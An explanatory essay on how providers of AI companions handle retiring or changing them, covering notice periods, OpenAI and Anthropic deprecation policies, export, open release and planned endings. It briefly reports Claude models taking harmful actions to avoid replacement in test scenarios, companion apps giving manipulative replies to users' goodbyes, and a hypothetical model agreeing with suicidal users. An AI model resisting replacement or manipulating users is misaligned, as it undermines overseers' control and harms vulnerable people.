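### Advance notice

A provider can warn users by email and in the app before it changes or closes a companion. The main expense is running the old service until the announced date, which a company short of money may not be able to afford.

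In *No Time to Say Goodbye*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) had 26 people talk to an AI companion in an immersive setting, then ended the interaction either suddenly or after a warning. People who got the warning felt less loss, and the difference was largest for sadness. The warning accounted for about a quarter of the variation in loss that remained after statistical adjustment (partial η² = 0.252), a large effect. The warning had no negative commercial impact in the short term.

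The warning seemed to help most among participants who related to the companion as if it were a person. It reduced their sense of loss by 1.55 standard deviations, compared with 0.81 for the others. But if each category held half the participants, each comparison involved only six or seven people with the warning and six or seven without. The 95% intervals would then be roughly 0.3 to 2.8 and −0.3 to 1.9, so the experiment can't establish that people who relate to a companion this way benefit more. The participants had also presumably just met the companion, so their reactions are a poor guide to how people feel when they lose one after three years.

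Advance notice usually makes an ending easier because it gives people time to save their conversations and say goodbye. But it can fail if it is emailed to an old address or doesn't say what will change. It also doesn't replace practical help. When researchers compared real disruptions, practical help was more clearly linked to lower distress than good communication was.

### How much notice OpenAI and Anthropic give

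Companies that own large models already have rules about notice, mainly for developers. OpenAI promises developers at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and three months' for specialised variants. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. Safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. An earlier version of the policy, OpenAI's *Deprecations*, added that developers would then get "as much notice as reasonably possible", but the current version leaves this out.

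In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring publicly released models. Actual notice periods have varied, and people who use ChatGPT directly have sometimes had much less notice than developers. The figures for o3 and GPT-4.5 come from The Decoder.

| Model | Where it ends | Final date | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | ChatGPT | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
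| GPT-4.5 | ChatGPT | 27 June 2026 | 30 days |
| o3 | ChatGPT | 26 August 2026 | 90 days |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI's service for developers | 14 January 2027 | 92 days |
| Claude Opus 3 | Anthropic's service for developers | 5 January 2026 | 189 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic's service for developers | 30 November 2026 | 61 days |

The 15 days' notice OpenAI gave before retiring GPT-4o is hard to defend. After the protests of August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would give "plenty of notice" if it ever retired the model, 9to5Mac reported. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business customers could keep using GPT-4o inside custom chatbots until 3 April, 64 days after the announcement, so they had about four times as long to switch models as people who relied on it as a companion.

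Developers who rent GPT-4o are getting 92 days' notice, although it looks like a generally available model, which should get six months. OpenAI gives no reason for the shorter notice in its list. If Ada runs on a rented model, her provider gets this kind of warning, but her user gets it only if the provider passes it on. A law on notice should therefore require companion providers to pass these warnings on to users promptly.

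### Access to old versions

A provider can keep an old version running beside the new one and let existing users choose between them. In the experiment on imaginary updates, people mourned less over a cold companion when they had the option to go back to the old version, but they still mourned.

Keeping an old model available is expensive because each model needs its own machines, with its weights loaded in the memory of expensive chips at all hours, even when few people are using it. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* says that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. Suppose the smallest set of machines that can run Ada's old model costs $30,000 a month. With 30,000 users, that is $1 each per month, but with 300 users it is $100 each, far more than a normal subscription.

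OpenAI (2026) justified retiring GPT-4o partly by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That is 100,000 people for every 100 million users. The figure may also understate demand. OpenAI had restored the model only for paying users, so if the 0.1% is a share of all users, many of those users had no way to choose GPT-4o.

Old versions also keep their faults. A provider can put newer filters around an old model, but then it may no longer seem like the same companion. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) quotes users who described companions as "trapped behind the Safety Layer" and looked for ways round it. Some faults are also part of what people liked. Removing the flattery from the April 2025 version of GPT-4o would have left its fans with a different companion.

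Providers can avoid most of these problems by keeping the old version available to existing users for a fixed period, with the right to withdraw it sooner if it proves dangerous. This gives people time to compare versions and say goodbye. Indefinite access prolongs the bond and requires the provider to keep testing and securing a model that fewer people use every year.

Anthropic has tried giving open-ended access to one retired model. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that paid users can still talk to Opus 3 after its retirement in January 2026, and that developers can apply for access. Anthropic does not promise this for other models.

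### Reasons about users and reasons about models

OpenAI explained GPT-4o's retirement entirely in terms of its users and products. It had restored the model because some subscribers wanted more time and liked its warmth. It then added more control over tone to newer models, and now wanted to focus on the models most people use. In its announcement, OpenAI did not consider whether GPT-4o had interests of its own.

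Anthropic is concerned about how retiring AI models affects people and how it might affect the models themselves, and it lists these concerns separately. Retirement disadvantages users who value a particular model and researchers who want to study it. It also creates a safety risk, because some Claude models took harmful actions to avoid replacement in fictional test scenarios. "Most speculatively", models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences.

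Some of Anthropic's measures are directed at the models themselves. Anthropic interviews models before retiring them and records any preferences they express, without promising to act on them. It also gave Opus 3 a newsletter for its essays after the model expressed interest in sharing its "musings". Anthropic presents such steps both as precautions about the models' welfare and as a way to reduce the safety risk, since a model may be less likely to resist a retirement it finds less concerning. These measures do not directly help someone who has lost a companion.

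Users' interests would be enough to justify some other measures. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, so it could bring them back for people who miss them, although preservation doesn't give anyone access in the meantime. Anthropic also publishes advice for people changing models. It wrote this advice after a trial interview in which Claude Sonnet 3.6's answers included a request for more support for users, so reasons based on users' interests were mixed with reasons based on the model's preferences. The advice would be just as useful if an employee had suggested it.

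Even a provider that is certain its models feel nothing would therefore have reason to preserve old weights and help users change models. It might also keep the interviews for safety reasons.

### Export

An export file usually contains the user's conversations, and perhaps the memory notes and any description the user wrote for the companion. It is cheap to produce, and European law already entitles users to much of what it contains. Many people will find it worth having just to reread.

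Rebuilding the companion from it is much harder. A companion's next reply, *r*, comes from a probability distribution:

$$r \sim P_{\theta}(r \mid s, m, h, u)$$

Here θ is the weights of the underlying model, *s* is the hidden instructions, *m* is what the software retrieves from memory, *h* is the recent conversation and *u* is the user's new message. A chat log supplies *h* and the raw material for *m*. A character profile supplies part of *s*, though the provider usually keeps the rest. Neither contains θ, so on another service the same text goes into different weights, and the companion may rarely make the kind of dry joke that used to be likely.

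The log still helps, because language models imitate examples. If Ada's user gives a new model twenty of Ada's best replies, the model will probably pick up some of their dryness. But it may be dry only in situations like those in the examples, and the log can't show how Ada would have reacted to later events.

The length of a chat history is another obstacle. The Chinese user who modelled a companion on her ex-boyfriend exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. At 40 tokens (word fragments) a message, that is 1.4 million tokens, too much for many models to take in at once and expensive to process with every reply. A new service therefore has to select a few passages, and it may choose the wrong ones. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (Natangelo, 2025) gives the example of a user who mentions a food allergy in the first session and plans meals in the fifth. The system may still have the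 note about the allergy but not retrieve it.

Natangelo treats memory, goals, self-correction, style and role as separate parts of continuity, any of which can fail while the others hold, which explains why a transfer can partly succeed. A rebuilt Ada, for example, might know all about the sister's cancer but joke about it at the wrong moment. The argument is conceptual and has not been tested on exported companions.

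Users of GPT-4o had this problem without leaving ChatGPT, where their old conversations continued on newer models by default. Poonsiriwong and colleagues quote a user who expected the new versions to have all the memories but thought "they wouldn't be the same beings I made those memories with."

Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations* suggests turning on memory and writing custom instructions, which Claude can draft from favourite conversations, but says these methods "can only go so far". It also advises people to try familiar prompts on newer models before the old one is retired, so export works best when the old and new versions are both available for a while.

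An archive painfully prolongs the bond for some users. Poonsiriwong and colleagues quote a user who kept loading old conversations and letters into new chats, only for the companion to "glitch, and die again". The user wrote, "I'm addicted and I can't stop this cyclical sequence of pain". A provider could reduce this risk by saying plainly that the file is a record and may not bring the companion back.

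### Local or open release

A provider can also release software that lets people run a companion themselves, as Embodied did with OpenMoxie for its robots. This helps only users who can install the software and keep it running.

Whether this is practical for a chatbot depends on the model's size. A model with 8 billion weights, each compressed to half a byte, takes up about 4 gigabytes and can run on an ordinary laptop. One with 400 billion needs about 200 gigabytes, which requires specialised equipment. If the companion uses a rented model, the companion's provider can release only the surrounding software. OpenAI normally retires even customised versions along with the model they are based on.

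Open release can prolong a bond for as long as the user wants, but the provider can no longer change the companion, even to repair it. If someone later finds that the model encourages self-harm, nobody can recall the copies. Open release is therefore a better last resort for a well-tested companion than for one that closed because it was unsafe. An escrow agreement can arrange the release in advance, but the provider still has to prepare software that outsiders can run.

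### Planned endings

A planned ending gives the user a clear last date and a way to mark it. To find out what such an ending should provide, Poonsiriwong and colleagues studied how people described losing or leaving a companion.

On 7 January 2026, the researchers collected posts from five Reddit forums, keeping 307,717 after removing deleted and empty ones. Two researchers independently read 500 random posts and agreed that 50 concerned the end or disruption of a relationship with an AI. Searching for words such as "deleted" and "goodbye" missed posts that only described a change in the AI's personality, so the researchers used a language model, GPT-5 mini, to find posts that might be relevant. On the 500 posts they had already read, it missed 9 of the 50 relevant ones and wrongly included 27 others. Across the whole collection, it picked out 86,551 posts, 84% of them from Character.AI's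 forum.

The researchers then read about 800 posts in six rounds. They labelled passages, compared them, and looked for cases that contradicted the patterns they were finding. They stopped after two rounds in a row added nothing new. Their final categories included how human the companion sounded in the post, whom the user held responsible for the change, and whether the user thought it was permanent.

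People who thought the loss was reversible tended to keep trying to fix it, while those who thought it was final more often looked back on the relationship and moved on. Users who ended the relationship themselves also seemed to find closure more easily, though there were fewer of them and some were in pain. One made rules, including "no 'one last message'", with the help of a different, non-romantic AI. Another, whose companion had helped her realise that she was transgender, left because she wanted to live her life outside "a digital space".

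This doesn't prove that a clear ending causes closure. People who choose to leave are probably readier to leave than people whose companion vanishes. People who post asking for help with a fix almost by definition think a fix is possible. Each post shows one moment, so the researchers couldn't follow anyone from loss to recovery.

Users who hoped for a reversal were also sometimes right. Replika's users got their old companions back after seven weeks, and GPT-4o returned after protests. A provider should therefore call a change permanent only if it doesn't intend to reverse it. If it announces a final date and then gives in to complaints, users will have good reason to doubt the next date it announces.

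Poonsiriwong and colleagues turned their findings, together with theories of grief and motivation, into four design principles:

- Closure, not ambiguous loss: the ending should be explicit, and users should be able to choose it themselves. In one prototype, the companion explains that their connection has a beginning, a middle and an end.
- Restoration, not rumination: the app should make room for grief and for getting on with life. The prototype reviews what the user has learned and how it has helped with friends and family.
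- Practice, not artificial intimacy: roleplay should be a rehearsal for dealing with people. A label marks it as roleplay, and an exit button stays visible.
- Relatedness, not dependency: the app should direct users towards other people, for instance by helping them write to a friend they haven't contacted for a while.

Nobody has yet tested these prototypes on users. They show the companion as a small cloud, because people expect clouds to disappear. Someone who has spent three years with Ada can't go back and begin with a cloud, so much of the design could help only new users. The design also assumes that users have people to turn to, though the researchers acknowledge that some don't and that some may prefer an AI.

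The first principle is the easiest to apply to existing companions. Providers need to give users an honest date, a short explanation and an optional farewell, which cost little beyond design and testing. Letting the companion improvise the farewell is risky, because over a third of the replies to users' goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues collected from popular apps were manipulative. Staff should write the farewell or at least check it. Providers have a financial reason to avoid planned endings, since every user who leaves contentedly may be a lost subscriber.

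### Removing an unsafe feature in 30 days

Suppose 40,000 people use a bedtime mode in Ada's app, in which the companion talks to them until they fall asleep. The provider discovers that after about an hour the underlying model sometimes stops following its safety instructions and agrees with users who say life isn't worth living. Engineers can't find a reliable fix, and a regulator orders the provider to remove the mode within 30 days. Daytime conversations are unaffected.

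The provider should reduce the danger before planning how users will say goodbye. It can end every session after 20 minutes, well before the failures appear, and immediately turn the mode off for children and for anyone who has recently mentioned suicide. Those users lose it abruptly, so trained staff should contact them the same day. For everyone else, the schedule might look like this.

| Day | What the provider does |
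|---|---|
| 1 | Limits sessions and tells users, in its own name, what will end, when and why, that it won't return, and what will stay |
| 2 | Opens an export of bedtime conversations, available until day 120 |
| 5 | Offers refunds, and a replacement to try: recorded stories in Ada's voice that staff have checked |
| 10 | Lets users choose their own last night, with an optional farewell that staff have written |
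| 23 | Sends a reminder |
| 30 | Turns the mode off for everyone |

The export should leave out passages in which the model encouraged despair, unless the user asks for them. Releasing the old version for home use is unacceptable, and so is keeping it available after day 30, because both would preserve the fault. If 2,000 of the users pay and each claims $30, refunds would total $60,000, which is affordable. Staff time would probably cost more, particularly for contacting people at risk.

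Letting people choose their last night with the companion is based on the finding about users who ended relationships themselves, but choosing within a deadline may help less than choosing freely. Some people will choose day 30 and still complain. The provider should answer them without reopening the decision.

If the provider's engineers found on day 9 that short sessions could fail too, the provider should turn the mode off that evening. It should explain the earlier date immediately and keep the refunds and the export available. It could offer the farewell as a recording.
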